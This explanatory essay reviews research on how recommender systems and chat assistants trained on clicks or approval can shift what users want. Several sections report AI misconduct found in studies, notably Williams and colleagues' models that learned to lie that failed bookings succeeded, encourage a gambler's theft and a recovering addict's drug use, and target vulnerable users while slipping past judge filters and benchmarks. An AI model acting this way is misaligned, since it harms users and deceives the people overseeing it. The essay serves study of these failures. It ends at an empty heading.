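# How learning systems change what their users want, and how far designers can foresee it

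## Preferences, choices and systems that learn from behaviour

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually from records of past behaviour. Video sites, social networks, music services and online shops all use them. Developers now also train AI assistants, the chat programs that run on large language models, partly on signs that users liked an answer. Both kinds of software learn from people, and what they show also affects people. Someone who sees cycling videos every evening may come to like cycling, and the next round of training will treat that liking as a fact about the user, whether or not the recommendations caused it.

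### Learning from clicks, watch time and ratings

Researchers usually divide user feedback into explicit and implicit, a division that *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reviews. Explicit feedback is a deliberate verdict, such as a like or a star rating. Implicit feedback is any other behaviour from which a company can infer what a user likes, such as a click or a pause while scrolling. It is far more plentiful, because people produce it by using the service. Systems also use one person's behaviour to predict another's, a method called collaborative filtering. TikTok gives the example of two users who have engaged with the same two videos. If one of them has also engaged with a third, the system may predict that the other will too.

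Deciding which behaviour to count is hard, and in 2021 YouTube described how its own choice had changed. In 2008 the site ranked videos by popularity and put them on one "Trending" page, which few people used. Clicks seemed a better guide to what each person wanted, but by 2011 the company had noticed that they were weak evidence. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon footage, for example, might click on several videos of people talking about the match before finding any. In 2012 YouTube added watch time, and views immediately dropped by 20%. Watch time was also flawed, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos they later regret. So the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people do not fill in a survey for every video, so a machine-learning model predicts the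 missing ratings. Engineers check its predictions against real ratings held out of its training data.

A feed also has to turn these signals into an order. X (2026) describes one method in the notes to its published code for the "For You" feed. For each candidate post, a neural network uses the user's history to estimate the probability of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, clicking, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for actions such as blocking, and adds up the results. Suppose a like counts 1 and a block counts −10 (invented figures). A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a block scores 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. A post with a 12% chance of a like and a 0.6% chance of a block scores 0.06 and ranks lower, although more people would like it. The weights need not be the same for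 everyone. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, the director says that time spent may matter more on a television, and a like more on a phone, where the button is easier to press.

### Learning from reward

Chat assistants are trained in several stages, and users' approval enters in the last. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these stages. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.) Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a rating, called the reward, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI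 combines several sources of reward, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In one April 2025 update, it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

The training changes the system's policy, the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed. An assistant's policy determines its reply from the conversation so far, and a feed's policy determines the next set of posts from the user's history.

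Users rate very few replies, so developers need a way to score the rest. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji, which users of Meta's assistant attach to about 0.1% of messages. They first trained a reward model, a second network that estimates how likely a reply is to receive a heart, on a million examples. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10% so that the network had enough of them to learn from. They then trained three versions of the assistant on a mix of rewards. All three versions used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while the weight for predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

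In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, the middle version earned 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the last earned 28% more. Hearts were so rare that the 28% increase amounted to about one extra heart per 3,600 replies. The share of replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Users had often put hearts on farewells, so saying goodbye was one way for the assistant to earn more reward. The trial measured a change in the assistant, and a count of hearts does not establish whether its users' tastes changed.

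Reinforcement learning can also take later rewards into account. The usual formula adds up the rewards at successive steps, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ (gamma, the discount factor) is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its value. With γ = 0, only the present step counts, and engineers call the system myopic. The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps that count appreciably. This horizon matters because a change in a user's taste brings in reward only at later steps. X's formula contains only actions on the post in question and has no term for what the same user will do next month.

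### Options, beliefs, choices and preferences

Suppose a woman who used to watch football clips now watches cycling clips, and her feed contributed to the change. At least four things could have happened.

The feed may simply contain less football, in which case she clicks on less of it because her options have changed. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use the term "choice architecture" for the setting in which people choose, and a feed is one such setting.

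Or she has seen several videos claiming that cycling cures back pain. She still wants a healthy back but has a new belief about how to get one. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) complain that people who write about recommenders often use "preference" for beliefs as well. The two are worth distinguishing, if only because a belief can be false and a correction may undo it.

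A third possibility is that the next clip starts by itself and she lets it run. Her choices have changed, but not her beliefs or how much she likes either sport. She has come to prefer cycling only in the fourth case, where she would pick it from a full menu, with accurate information and autoplay off. A preference here means what a person would choose or rate higher, as far as others can infer it from what the person does or says. Franklin and colleagues define preference more broadly, to include any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a sense of liking or disliking.

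These four overlap. Franklin and colleagues describe behaviour and preference as causes of one another, since people do what they like and also come to like what they have been doing. Repeated exposure can also increase liking, so changing people's options may end up changing their preferences. The possibility that a change in behaviour will change tastes weakens a common defence of behavioural "nudges", which is that they steer what people do without forcing anyone or removing options. It also means that no feed is neutral. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, state that any recommender policy will have some influence on user preferences.

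A preference shift is any change in a person's preferences over time. The induced shift is the part that would not have happened without the system. If a friend had already talked the woman into buying a bicycle, most of her shift might have happened anyway. Finding the induced part therefore requires a baseline, an account of what her preferences would have been without the feed.

### Why neither choices nor answers show preferences directly

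Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, from stated preferences, which they learn by asking. Recommenders rely mostly on revealed preferences. Franklin and colleagues report that the industry has largely moved away from ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well. But predicting what people will do is different from finding out what they want.

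Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who has eaten most of a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. They treat the reflective self's interests as the user's own. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.

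In an illustrative example, the reflective self gets value from ten items a visit on average, each worth 1.5, and every item watched takes up time worth 1 to the user elsewhere. Without the impulsive self, a visit lasts ten items and leaves the user 5 better off. If each item has an 80% chance of hooking the impulsive self, the user watches four more items on average after the reflective self has had enough, so the visit lasts 14 items and the gain falls to 1. At 90%, the user watches nine extra items and loses 4, and a user who foresees this stops coming altogether. Until then, the company sees visits getting longer. In the model, the company's only aim is its users' welfare, but it goes wrong by judging their welfare by the length of visits. With other content (the paper's comparison is a bowl of salad), longer visits do mean happier users, so visit length alone cannot distinguish the two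 cases.

*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) similarly distinguishes revealed preferences from considered preferences, which are the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Many users complain about online outrage but still click on it.

More data of the same kind would not remove the difficulty. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observation alone cannot establish both what people want and how rationally they pursue it, unless the observer adds assumptions about what is good for them. For example, a rational person who loves chips and a dieter with weak self-control can eat a bowl of chips in exactly the same way.

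Asking people about their preferences has its own problems. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) advises against treating a rating as a measure of one true degree of preference, because it depends on the wording of the question, the rater's mood, the points of comparison and how long ago the person used the item. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) points out that users often know too little about what is on offer to have fully formed preferences. Answers can also shape later views. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers secretly altered the answers people had given, and the participants often adjusted their views to fit the altered answers.

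*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the stated interests of 698 news readers with their clicks. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, compared with 62% when readers were matched at random to other readers' lists. The average overlap between stated interests and most-clicked categories was only 0.23, on a scale where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical lists. Stated interests therefore carry some information about clicks, but not much. The gap does not show whether the stated interests or the clicks misrepresent what readers want, since readers can click only on the news that the service shows them.

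### A hundred users

These problems become harder when a system keeps learning from its users. Ashton and Franklin list three possible reasons why its predictions improve: the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

A small example shows how alike these can look. A site has 100 users, and on each visit a user picks either sport or music. Fifty of them pick sport with probability 0.8 and the other fifty with probability 0.4. The site scores its software by the share of picks the software predicts correctly.

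| Situation | Users | Prediction | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known about individuals | 100 | Sport for everyone | 60% |
| Software has learned who is who | 100 | Sport for the first group, music for the second | 70% |
| Second group leaves | 50 | Sport for everyone | 80% |
| Exposure raises the second group's probability of sport to 0.8 | 100 | Sport for everyone | 80% |

The first figure is the average of 80% and 40%. Once the software can tell the groups apart, it does better to predict music for the second group. That prediction is right 60% of the time, so overall accuracy rises to 70%, the average of 80% and 60%. More data or computing power can't raise accuracy any further for these users, because the remaining errors come from the users' own variability. Any gain beyond 70% has to come from a change in who the users are or in what they pick.

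Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this kind of change "auto-induced distributional shift" in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. It occurs when a system's outputs alter its own input data, including its users. The direction of the change does not matter for accuracy, which would also have reached 80% if exposure had pushed the second group towards music instead, with a 0.2 probability of choosing sport.

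The score is the same whether users leave or their tastes change, though these are very different events for the users. An engineer can tell them apart by counting users, or by following the same individuals over time if newcomers have replaced those who left. The last row of the table is harder to interpret. A rise from 0.4 to 0.8 in someone's picks could reflect a new taste, a new belief, or a page on which music has become hard to find. It might also have happened without the site. Even clear evidence that the site changed someone's taste wouldn't show whether they mind, since people also have preferences about their own preferences.

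This raises the questions of how changes like these arise when nobody intends them, and whether designers can foresee them before release, while they can still choose a different design.

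## How changing users can raise a system's score

A system can score higher because its users' tastes have changed, and training may then reinforce whatever the system did to change them. Engineers may stop that reinforcement by removing the gain in score, but the system can still change tastes as a side effect.

### Drift without an incentive

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, analysed a feed trained only to predict what each user will like, with no reward for changing the user. Their model describes each item by a list of numbers, such as a film's length or how strongly it counts as a comedy, and each user by a matching list of weights. The program scores an item by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. A score of zero means a predicted 50% chance that the user will like the item, and higher scores mean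 higher chances. The program picks items partly at random, favouring those with high scores. After each reaction, it adjusts the weights to make its predictions more accurate.

The preferences of users in the model still drift. When the program expects a user to like an item, her real chance of liking it is slightly higher than predicted, and when it expects her to dislike an item, her real chance of liking it is slightly lower. The gap is widest for moderate scores and closes as opinions become firm. This drift is meant to represent someone who enjoys an article and then wants to read more like it.

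An item with a score of 0.5 has a predicted 62% chance of being liked. For the least impressionable simulated users, the real chance is 69%. The user likes the item more often than predicted, so the program raises the score, on average to 0.57, or 64%. Each correction is reasonable given the data, but the real chance of her liking the item has already risen by the time the program makes it, in this case to 71%.

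The process would settle at a fixed point, a set of weights for which the average correction is zero. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, if the items' features are not redundant, the only fixed point is a user whose weights are all zero and who therefore has a 50% chance of liking any item. They also proved that this point is unstable. From any other starting point, the overall size of the weights grows with every update, so even a user with faint preferences moves further from indifference. (Facebook simplifies this in its summary of the research, stating that no fixed point exists.) If the features are also uncorrelated and on a common scale, every score moves further from zero in the direction it already had, so mild likes and dislikes become strong ones.

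Simulations of the model took their starting weights from real ratings of films and songs. In every run the weights grew, and the items separated into those the user was almost certain to like and those she was almost certain not to. The narrowing was faster when the program concentrated on its top-scoring items. In another simulation, a small share of the catalogue represented objectionable content, and the simulated users began with some leaning towards it. The chance that the program would show such items kept rising, even when they made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Recommendations moved towards them through ordinary items that resembled them.

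Real people supplied only the starting points for these runs. Every later reaction came from the assumed drift, and that assumption accounts for much of the result, because it defines users as always slightly ahead of the predictions. Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week trial on Facebook, in which showing less borderline nudity to people who had been seeing a lot of it raised their likes, comments and other interactions by up to 2%. The trial tested a remedy but didn't establish whether anyone's tastes had drifted.

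Other assumptions about people lead to other outcomes. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), a user's profile is a weighted average of the profile she started with and the items she has consumed. The starting profile keeps pulling her back, and under the paper's conditions her profile converges exponentially fast to a unique point, which may be some distance from where she began. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) assumes instead that people move towards recommended items they already lean towards, and away from those they lean against. If the system shows the same item every time, a user who leans slightly towards it ends up liking it as much as possible, while a similar user who leans slightly against it ends up disliking it as much as possible.

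Users can also ignore what the feed offers. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West try to explain two findings that seem to conflict. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations reach more and more partisan, conspiratorial or false content, yet records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content by other routes, such as links from other websites. They argue that most people get little out of such content and skip it when they have a choice, and the system may then recommend it less. Determining which of these models fits a given group of people requires measurements of how they respond, as well as mathematics.

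*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* describes a drift in which a user likes an item more each time she is shown it. A system that aims for high ratings can therefore do nearly as well as possible by repeating any one item that she mildly likes. This raises its score by changing the user, so the system doesn't have to find out what she would like best.

### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

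On the site with 100 users, too, predictions could not be right more than 70% of the time until the less predictable users left or changed. Training would not necessarily lead the software to drive them away, and Krueger and colleagues introduced three terms to separate having an incentive from acting on it. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner (a program in training) if that learner would take up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

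On the imaginary site, there is an incentive to drive away the second group. But if training compares each prediction only with the pick that immediately follows, a departure next week has no effect on today's correction, and the incentive stays hidden. Even when the incentive is revealed, a learner may not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which items make people leave. Good behaviour in a complicated system may therefore only mean that the learner has not yet found the higher-scoring alternative. To avoid this problem, Krueger and colleagues devised tasks so simple that any learner to which the incentive was revealed would very probably pursue it.

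In one of these tests, a program predicts two random numbers, A and B, at every step, and training penalises the squared error of each prediction. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected error on any single step. But whenever the prediction for B exceeds 0.5, A is exactly zero at the next step.

Suppose A and B each normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both then gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for B adds about 0.25 (the square of 0.5), so the error in the first step is 2.25. At the next step A contributes no error, and the total for that step falls to 1.25. Over two steps, the error is 3.5 with the higher prediction and 4 with zeros. The program's score improves because A has become easier to predict, even though its predictions of B are worse.

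Ordinary training passed the test. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the error at the present step, and for B that adjustment points back towards zero on average. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of training on top of this, using population-based training. This method runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed the test.

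Each correction responds to random draws, so a learner's prediction for B can land above 0.5 by chance. Learners that stay there for a while tend to have lower errors when the outer loop compares results, so it copies them. Larger populations contain more of these outliers, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy them. Failures became more common in both cases, even though the measure of error stayed the same. An engineer could add such a loop to make training more efficient without realizing that it also changes which strategies succeed.

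Another test uses reinforcement learning and a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a program plays each round against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the present round, but it lowers the next round's reward by 1. A program that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The experimenters set the discount factor to zero so that only the present round counted, which means a truly myopic learner should defect. Defection is the desired result here, because a learner that cooperates is giving up reward now to improve its circumstances later. A recommender that changes its users would be making the same trade-off.

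As before, ordinary training passed and population-based training often failed. It sometimes failed even when the outer loop compared results after every round, so a longer view can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation between successive moves also contributed. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to collect the better rewards in the bottom row. Cooperation then looks better in the comparison, although the present move did not cause the good result.

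To check this, they tried Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. They used no outer loop and again counted only the present round. In three of the five runs they plotted, the program went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. The first defection after a spell of cooperation earns 0.5, but each further one earns −0.5, so the estimate for defecting soon falls to about the level of the estimate for cooperating. Across all 30 runs, the program failed to learn to defect in ten, and only when the experimenters had given it a particular starting state and one artificial memory of defecting. The result shows that setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little indication of how often the problem would arise in practice.

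Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the program puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. The top article always increases the user's interest in its topic. Users become more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interests them. The experiment tested whether an outer loop that selects for accuracy makes these changes larger. It can't show whether recommendations change people, because both kinds of change are built into the simulation.

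With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner than with ordinary training, the mix of users and their interests both changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience. The extra change appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training produced less change than ordinary training. This suggests, according to the paper, that only relatively strong learners could exploit the incentive. If that holds more widely, a weak early version of a system could look harmless even though a stronger version trained in the same way would not be. The pattern also depended on the settings, holding when the user types started out about equally common and when the mix of users changed faster than their interests did.

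Context swapping, the remedy they tried, trains several learners in separate copies of the same environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner sacrifices reward to make its environment easier, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage when the outer loop compares them. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, although with small populations and very short intervals the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

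Swapping did not work in the news recommender. With an outer loop, it had no noticeable effect on how much the users changed, and without one, it mainly made learning harder. The copies begin with identical users but grow apart as those users change, so the best recommendations in one copy may be poor ones in the next. The simple tests avoided this problem because every copy followed the same rules throughout. Real audiences are more like the recommender's users, because they differ from one another and keep changing.

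Even a remedy that worked would only hide the incentive to change users, who could still change by accident, as they do in the drift models. Krueger and colleagues see this as only partly a drawback, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument. A system with an incentive to keep users' preferences fixed would work against those changes too.

### How far ahead the training counts

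A short optimisation horizon may reduce a system's incentive to change its users, because doing so often lowers its score at first and raises it later. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that training with a long horizon gives recommenders an incentive to manipulate preferences, but that myopic systems can also cause systematic, unwanted shifts. Two small examples from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how both can be true. They use a formal model in which the user's own scoring of the system's actions can change.

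The first example concerns Bob, an imaginary user who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the system can expose him to them or do nothing. Doing nothing scores 10. The first exposure scores −100, but it turns Bob into a believer who values each further exposure at 100.

| Steps counted | Total for doing nothing | Total for exposing Bob every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
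| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

A system that counts only one or two steps scores higher by leaving Bob alone, but one that counts three or more scores higher by influencing him. Similarly, if the rewards continue indefinitely, influence scores higher when the discount factor γ is above 0.55. Bob's original self would object to every exposure, but his objection lowers the total only once, through the initial −100, because each reward comes from Bob as he is at that moment. The same is true of a feed that counts clicks, since each click comes from the user as they are when they click.

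Carroll and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. It covers settings with finitely many situations, no randomness, and a user who has only two possible ways of scoring the system's actions. One action, which the system must be able to reach, permanently switches the user from the first way of scoring to the second. If the system can get a higher long-run average reward per step after the switch than it ever could without it, then for any sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises total reward will make the switch. Reaching and making the switch can lose only a finite amount of reward, while the gain recurs at every later step, so over a long enough horizon the total gain exceeds the loss.

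These conditions are strict, since real people respond unpredictably and sometimes change back. The theorem does not cover Bob, because he returns to his old views if the system does nothing, although the arithmetic in his case is much the same. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which training may never find. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, it shows when an incentive is present, but not whether a given learner would pursue it.

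In the clickbait example, by contrast, a short horizon leads the system to change the user for the worse, and a longer one corrects this. A misleading headline gets more engagement than an honest one at first, but it leaves the reader disillusioned with the site. Suppose that ordinary news earns 5 per visit, while clickbait earns 7 on the first visit and cuts every later visit to 2 (invented figures). A system that counts only one visit chooses clickbait. Over two visits, however, ordinary news earns 10 and clickbait 9, and over ten visits they earn 50 and 25. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. An assistant can also win approval without a long horizon, by flattering a user in a single reply.

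Bob and the clickbait reader are constructed cases, with payoffs that Carroll and colleagues chose to prove that such failures can occur. They don't draw on measurements of real users, so they can't establish how common either pattern is, or at what horizon a real feed would switch from one to the other. They do show that neither a shorter nor a longer horizon is always safer.

A longer horizon makes new kinds of influence possible, because a system can't learn a ten-step strategy if its training covers only five steps. It also gives a change that lowers the score at first more time to make up the loss, as with Bob. Delayed harm can now count toward the total, but only if it eventually lowers the score, which doesn't happen when a user becomes miserable but keeps clicking. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender in which lengthening the horizon removes the reward for clickbait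 but lets the system discover ways to addict its users.

Lengthening the horizon can make influence first better and then worse than leaving the user alone. In another of their constructed cases, leaving the user alone adds 1 to the score at each step. Influence subtracts 10 from the score at each of the first two steps, then adds 9 at the third, and the amount falls by one at each later step. Influence gives the higher total for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and leaving the user alone does better at shorter or longer horizons. An engineer who tested the system only at horizons of 3 and 20 would therefore miss the range where influence scores higher.

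It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Consider a recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. It chooses one video at a time without an explicit plan, but the length of a session depends on later recommendations, so the prediction already reflects them. Engineers then retrain the predictor on sessions the recommender produced, and the recommender uses the new predictions to pick videos. Carroll and colleagues point out that this cycle is, in effect, a standard method of reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly estimates the long-term value of its actions and takes the best one. If the estimates are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy that training with a long horizon would have produced.

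They add that accurate estimates are hard to get, real audiences keep changing, and companies usually filter and reorder recommendations before showing them. Nobody had yet studied how much these complications weaken the effect. They still suggest judging a regularly retrained recommender by the longest period its measures of success cover. By that standard, X's published formula has a short horizon because it scores only actions on the post itself. The horizon could be longer in practice if a company also compares several versions of a feed over a month and keeps the best-performing one, which would select among versions much as the outer loop selected among learners.

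## Language models trained on users' approval

Researchers can check whether training leads a language model to influence its users, as in the examples of Bob and the clickbait reader. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did so in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training a chat model on the approval of simulated users.

### Why a thumbs-up is easy to game

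Feedback is gameable when a system can win approval by harmful means. A thumbs-up is gameable partly because people like answers that agree with them. They also tend to rate an answer as soon as they read it, while bad advice may take months to do damage. And they see only the conversation, so if an assistant reports a successful flight booking when the booking software returned an error, the user can't immediately tell. A few people may also reward harmful answers on purpose.

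Paid raters share some of these weaknesses. But a model in training usually has no information about the rater who will score its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. When a user scores the answer, the model can use the conversation, and sometimes notes from earlier ones, to predict what that user will reward.

Meta found further quirks in ratings from real users of its social chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that people often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups scores long answers above clarifying questions. People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, and the paper compares the result to the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

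### Four kinds of conversation

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model, told to take the user's point of view, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They updated the model on both groups using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), then used the new version in the next round. KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback because it needs only examples labeled good or bad, not comparisons between two answers to the same prompt.

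The conversations began from about 128,000 scenarios in 28 sub-environments, such as gambling or hotel reservations, which fell into four settings.

| Setting | Sub-environments | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | The user is tempted by a harmful habit | Encourage the habit and leave out its costs |
| Booking | 4 | The booking software fails, and the user can't see this | Hide the error, or talk the user out of booking |
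| Action advice | 8 | The user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Play down the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | 4 | The user's question gives away their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training the model behaved well, except that it gave some bad advice on risky acts and tended fairly strongly to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In therapy-talk runs where half the users rewarded encouragement, the rate of harmful replies to those users reached 100% in the most harmful sub-environments. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. A trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the stock so that nobody would notice.

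In the booking setting, simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant admitted an error. The model learned instead to report that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to ask whether the user wanted to travel in such bad weather. Behavior learned in one setting sometimes carried over to another. For example, a model trained on action advice consistently lied about bookings.

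Little of this is preference change in the sense used here. A false booking report gives the user a false belief, and one-sided advice about smoking may change only the user's choice. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because the model exploits flaws in how users rate answers. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in the users themselves. Their experiment shows what models trained on approval will do to earn it, but not whether this would change users' preferences.

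### Two users in a hundred

In the basic runs, every user rewarded harmful answers. That is least plausible in therapy conversations, since many people would rather hear a hard truth, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated therapy users vulnerable. Each conversation opened with notes that imitated an assistant's memory of earlier chats. The notes implied that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the rest sound advice.

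An example with invented figures shows how this can raise ratings. Suppose a vulnerable user rates encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 7.

| Policy, with 2% of users vulnerable | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Sound advice for everyone | 6.94 |
| Encourage vulnerable users, sound advice for the rest | 7.04 |

The targeted policy scores highest, but only by 0.10. A developer watching average ratings would hardly see a difference, and 49 out of 50 conversations would look fine.

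Targeting also needs a cue that reliably identifies vulnerable users. With these ratings, encouragement raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a cue would have to be more than 49 times as common among them as among the rest to meet that condition. The notes were close to a perfect cue because the experimenters had them written to match how each user would rate. Real signs of vulnerability are probably less clear.

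Follow-up runs used equal numbers of vulnerable and other users and varied the cues that distinguished them. In one, the notes described vulnerable users as liking red and the others as liking blue, and the model learned to target the vulnerable users faster than it had from notes about gullibility. Williams and colleagues suspect that describing a user as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful. Without notes, the model could still target vulnerable users if the wording of their message was fairly revealing. When the wording was less revealing, the model struggled in conversations with a single reply but had no trouble when there were two. When both groups sent identical opening messages, so that only the rest of the conversation could distinguish them, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

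### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing safety examples from two public collections into every round of training. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training, whatever rating the user had given. Depending on the version, it followed a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm. One version kept the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

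In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to steer users away from booking. The judge could see the failed booking, and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception, yet it still passed many replies that cast doubt on the trip. Because those replies kept getting good ratings while the lies were filtered out, training moved the model towards the behaviour that the judge was worse at spotting. Users are worse at spotting it too, since they will eventually notice a missing ticket but may never find out why the assistant advised against going.

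In therapy talk and politics, the filter failed in a different way. The judge detected most of the open harm, and the conversations that passed were much milder than the model's usual output. Training on these borderline cases still made the model produce plainly harmful replies.

Standard tests often missed the problem. Williams and colleagues used one test of toxic language and two of sycophancy, which check whether a model changes a quiz answer to suit the user or praises a poem more when the user claims to like it. Even models trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users in therapy talk were vulnerable, the scores before and after training did not differ. Adding safety data improved the scores but left most of the harm, so a developer who relied on them could mistake a harmful model for a safer one. A general test is unlikely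 to include the cue that triggers the behaviour. Having a judge model read conversations like those used in training works better for detecting open harm, but only the developer has those conversations, and the judge still misses subtle steering.

Asking the model for its reasons gave mixed evidence. In one comparison, a man three days clean of methamphetamine asks whether a small dose would get him through the working week. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote in its private reasoning that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back, then encouraged him to take the dose. When the notes described him as open to other ways of handling stress, the model advised against taking it. More often, the model justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. Such reasoning can reveal a problem, but it does not necessarily describe the process that produced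 the reply.

### Would real users reward this?

An obvious objection is that no real person rated anything. Parts of the simulation were also unrealistic, because the booking software always failed and users who took a harmful risk tended to have a good experience and rate the assistant higher. Williams and colleagues accept this, but reply that they set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They add that the 2% result makes the realism of the average user less important, since it is enough for a small minority to give this kind of feedback. Running the experiment on real people would mean repeatedly releasing a model that might harm them. They also cite a study with human participants by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on people's judgements led models to mislead them about whether answers were correct.

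The experiment is good evidence that such behaviour can arise. For it to arise in a commercial assistant, a minority of users must be vulnerable, the model must have cues it can use to identify them, and approval must carry enough weight in training. In the basic experiment, approval was nearly the whole reward, whereas OpenAI and Meta combine it with other rewards. The experiment also did not settle whether a longer optimisation horizon increases the harm. Exploratory runs with horizons of up to ten steps were too unstable to produce significantly more harm than runs with horizons of one or two.

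### Larger models and other training methods

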